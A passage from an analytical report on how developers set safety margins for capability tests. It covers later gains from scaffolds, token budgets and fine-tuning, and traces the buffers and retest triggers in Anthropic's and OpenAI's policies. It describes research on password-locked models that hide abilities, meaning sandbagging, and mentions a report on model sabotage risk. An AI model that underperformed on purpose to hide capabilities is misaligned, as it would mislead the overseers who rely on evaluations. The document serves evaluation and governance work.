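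But budgets also add to the later gain *g(T)*, because tokens get cheaper. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling. If the price of tokens halved every year (an invented rate), an attacker with a fixed sum to spend would gain about 5 more points a year without any new technique.

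### Fine-tuning

Safety cases rely on fine-tuning to reveal abilities that prompting misses. To test whether it does, researchers "lock" a model by training it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether someone without the password can recover the ability. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering the model by altering its internal activity failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) partly overturns the steering result. Its version of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models and recovered hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code. Testers could therefore use it as a second check when fine-tuning fails to reveal an ability.

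In these experiments, the researchers themselves had locked an intact ability. A lock that developed in some other way might be harder to remove, and the results are weak evidence about an ability that is only half formed. The closest evidence for that case is *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion parameters on synthetic records of hacking challenges. The model's success rate on one capture-the-flag benchmark rose from 2.0% to 7.7%, which is nearly four times as high but still poor. A score can't show whether the training released an existing ability or taught a new one, but the developer of an open model has to allow for both.

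### Forecasting agent performance

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores for early 2026 in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to leading models' Elo ratings against their release dates. These ratings come from a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo rating to benchmark score. On past data from 38 models, this method had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, though some test periods were as short as two months.

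They made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The "low-elicitation" forecast assumed a simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The "high-elicitation" forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards. For January 2026, the low-elicitation forecasts were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, and the high-elicitation forecasts were 87% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they had no results from strong elicitation and made a single forecast of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

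*tdko's shortform*, a forum post from around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, provides an interim check on the software forecast. It put the best SWE-bench score at about 75%. For the high forecast to come true, the score had to rise another 12 points in the remaining five months. This doesn't settle whether it did, but the low- and high-elicitation forecasts differed by 33 points, far more than the method's typical error.

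Forecasts underestimated how quickly models would improve at hacking. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI later cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then significantly outperformed the faster trend. Over a year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every 8 months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Both estimates came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year.

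All of these forecasts describe successive new models, whereas *g(T)* is the improvement in a single, unchanged model. The most relevant result in Pimpale and colleagues' paper, which they mention only in passing, is therefore that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 29 points. On Cybench, their low and high forecasts were only 11 points apart, and they thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into eliciting hacking performance. If so, a developer that bases its allowance for later gains on the published record will set it too low in domains where few people have tried to elicit performance.

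A developer could get a better estimate by keeping an old model and retesting it every few months with the best scaffold, budget and fine-tuning data then available. The rise in its score would measure *g(T)* directly for that model, though a newer model might gain more from the same techniques.

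## How to set the margin and decide when to test again

A developer that retests an old model can measure how much capability the model has gained, but only afterwards. Before release, the developer has to choose how large a gain to allow for (the margin) and how long to wait before the next test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set numbers for both in 2023. By 2026 it had dropped the number for the margin and kept only a rough interval between reports.

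### The sixfold buffer

The numbers appeared in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), in which the company promised to pause training or delay releases if its safeguards fell behind its models. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2 and needed fairly ordinary precautions. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. These needed much stronger safeguards, so Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only by arguing that the model could not do the things that defined ASL-3.

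Anthropic measured the distance to ASL-3 in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. If a developer doubles its training compute and finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

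The buffer mainly protected against overshooting during training. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could grow almost fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level. But that would leave a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5, for everything else, including scaffolds invented later. A finished model that narrowly avoided the warning would have the full factor of six.

In the worked example of compute-equivalent gain, one new scaffold was worth a factor of 5.6, which barely fits inside a sixfold buffer. The scaffold and a second technique together were worth 28 if their gains multiplied, which is nearly five times that buffer, and both figures exceed a 1.5-fold buffer. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute by general measures, such as how well a model predicts text, while the gain from a scaffold varies from task to task.

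Anthropic made a separate allowance for techniques it already knew. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous things immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of "the total training cost". The company later summarised this as 1% of compute, but the original limit is on cost. The further work includes scaffolding, tools and prompting as well as fine-tuning. The 1% rule accounts for the missed ability *u*, and the sixfold buffer has to cover the later gain *g(T)*.

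The tests for autonomy had further margins built in. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads to poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, on the reasoning that someone could easily improve a 10% success rate. Passing half the tasks would trigger the warning. The rule is a little less cautious than it looks, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a

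$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

chance of at least one success in ten, so testers would miss the ability about a third of the time.

Each attempt could cost up to roughly $1,000, about the price of eight hours of an expert's time. Setting the limit in dollars was a good choice because the same budget buys a longer attempt as tokens get cheaper. A repeated test therefore detects gains that a fixed token limit would miss.

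If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic also planned to stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

### A forecast in place of a number

In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes what went wrong in the first year. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions because they could not confidently predict a buffer with their methods. Some tests also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, and it may have been right about its own tests. But Davidson and colleagues put the gain from chain of thought at more than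 ninefold on many tasks, so the gain missed by leaving out one well-known technique could exceed the whole buffer.

The second version of the policy, which took effect that month, dropped the sixfold figure and instead required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic's assessment had to leave headroom in case someone made the model dangerous after stealing it in the months after testing, or by modifying it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that estimating these future effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

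To make the showing, staff had to identify the most likely and most serious ways of causing harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, meet a standard for elicitation, and make a forecast.

When eliciting capabilities, testers had to assume that an attacker might steal the model or get around its safeguards, so they worked with versions that had no safety training. They had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The required minimum was only basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Clymer and colleagues go further and ask testers to train the model on the proxy task itself.

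The forecast consisted of two informal estimates, one of how much widely available techniques might improve the results and one of how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round of testing. Anthropic hoped to improve these estimates enough to rely on them for judgments about risk, which implies that it could not do so yet.

Anthropic required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed, or when six months of new elicitation methods had accumulated. The second trigger also applied to existing models. Anthropic measured it in calendar time because it had no metric for the improvements in elicitation. It had lengthened the interval from three months because the shorter one led teams to prioritize testing often over testing well.

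Whether six months is short enough depends on the size of the buffer and the speed of later gains. Suppose that enhancements multiply the effective compute of a fixed model by 5.6 over a year, or by 28 in a worse case, and that they do so at a steady rate. Both rates are invented, borrowed from the worked example. A sixfold buffer then lasts

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 28} \approx 6.5 \text{ months}$$

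in the worse case. The other combinations follow in the same way.

| Buffer at the time of the test | Lasts, if gains reach 5.6-fold in a year | Lasts, if gains reach 28-fold in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.5-fold | 2.8 months | 1.5 months |

The policy allowed about a month for testing and a decision once an assessment was due, so the interval was actually closer to seven months. At the faster rate, gains over that period would slightly exceed even a full sixfold buffer. Real gains also arrive in jumps, and a much better scaffold could appear the week after a test.

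The word "surprising" weakens this standard. If a new scaffold makes a model dangerous four months after its assessment, the developer can always say the scaffold was a surprise. Anthropic could have prevented this by stating in advance how large a gain it was prepared for, so that reviewers could later check whether the forecast had been reasonable.

It was much clearer what would happen if staff could not make the showing. Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. The company expected this might happen well before a model was demonstrably close to the threshold. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Doubt about later gains counts against the model, so a poor forecast can lead to stronger safeguards.

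### When the margin ran out

Anthropic applied this rule to biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At the time, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company activated ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model could do this.

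The evidence did not become much clearer afterwards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

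An inability argument can therefore fail long before anyone proves the model is dangerous. In May 2025, the easy tests had stopped separating safe models from dangerous ones, and the harder evidence took too long to collect. That was enough for the argument to fail, even without a measured score above the threshold. A developer that wants to keep using inability arguments needs harder tests ready before its models pass the current ones.

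The next difficulty came in AI research, where Anthropic's 2025 policy set the dangerous threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could rule this out by showing that a model fell short of an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model reached the checkpoint, staff had to test for the threshold itself. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, so as not to rely on those assessments alone.

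Two weeks later, the third version of the policy removed that threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept only a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Raising a threshold restores the margin without any change in the model. There may be good reasons to do it, but a developer whose inability argument depends on the new threshold needs to explain why the old level is no longer dangerous enough to count.

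### Risk Reports

The third version also replaced the retesting triggers. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report describes the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy has no numerical buffer and no trigger based on effective compute.

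A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication, so its information can be about seven months old by the time the next one appears. The reports cover older models, but the policy does not explicitly require staff to rerun old tests with new scaffolds. It also drops the general rule that failing to show a model is below the threshold counts as crossing it.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the changes. It had already dropped the buffer in 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict exactly how large the buffer needed to be. It also found that thresholds set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Finally, it argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry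 should do.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, reacted badly to the change at first but later became more positive. They think it is better to admit constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, and they value the new reports. They also repeat an argument for the change that bears directly on inability claims: under the old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

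The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objected that the new policy drops the effective compute checkpoints and doesn't require anything to happen before a release. He considered three to six months a long time when new models appear every two months, though he was partly reassured that Anthropic would publish an update alongside a significantly stronger model. More broadly, he complained that Anthropic promises a "strong argument" for safety and then judges for itself whether the argument is strong.

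Losing the sixfold buffer matters less than it seems, since Anthropic had never shown that its tests provided one. It is more serious to lose the second version's rule that a developer had to strengthen its safeguards if it could not estimate later gains. Under the third version, the developer can describe the uncertainty in a report and carry on.

### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI relied on inability arguments until at least the spring of 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that, until then, the company was confident its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of the models' own limitations. The framework sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of threat, and the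 safeguards must be in place during development.

OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. It adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It treats the result of any single round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get out of the model. The framework describes the problem correctly but does not quantify it. OpenAI commits to account for the uncertainty in its assessments, watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests "as needed".

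The rules for reopening a decision have a similar gap, because every trigger is something OpenAI does. The framework applies again to an existing model if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys the model, for example by allowing fine-tuning or adding a major feature, so that the earlier report no longer applies. It also applies again if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain. If an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the deployment stays the same, and OpenAI has to notice the scaffold and decide that it matters.

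OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the point about lower bounds and adds "appropriate safety margins". As an example of a margin, it says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This resembles Anthropic's earlier rule about failed showings. Staff can use it to decide what to do when in doubt, but it does not specify how much future improvement they have to rule out. A team could follow it while considering only current scaffolds, and so leave no margin for better ones developed later.

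The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) states the purpose of a margin more explicitly. Developers should account for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment, but they choose the margin's size. OpenAI's framework also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues wanted something similar from Google DeepMind. For an inability argument, a useful condition would be specific, such as a public scaffold that raises a similar model's score on hacking tasks by more than 10 points.

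### Models already on sale

Anthropic lost its margin in biology, and much of its margin in AI research, by training better models. Its log of policy changes up to May 2026 records no case in which it strengthened safeguards because someone had improved a model after its release. This is only weak evidence that gains after release are small, because developers concentrate their testing on new models, and people who build a better scaffold will usually try it on the newest model they can get.

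The closest to a documented case of a model crossing a dangerous threshold after release is a result from Pimpale and colleagues, who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29 points higher on software tasks with the best public scaffold than with a simple one. But the tasks were ordinary programming, and the result does not show that the model crossed a dangerous threshold.

Developers still need to consider older models when newer ones have safeguards. Suppose a new model has filters that block questions about biological weapons, while an older one was released without them because it was too weak to help build such weapons. An attacker who can't get past the filters has a reason to build a better scaffold for the older model.

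A retesting rule therefore needs both a date and a list of events. The date limits how long a gain can go unnoticed, and the developer can derive the date from its buffer and forecast, as in the table above. The events should include outside changes, such as a much better public scaffold or a sharp fall in the price of tokens, and the developer's own decisions to add tools or open up fine-tuning. When one of these events occurs, the developer should rerun the dangerous capability tests on every model it still offers without the stronger safeguards.

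A company that serves its models from its own computers also has an easier option than forecasting how much further an old model might improve. It can retire the old model when the date arrives, or put the new model's filters in front of it.
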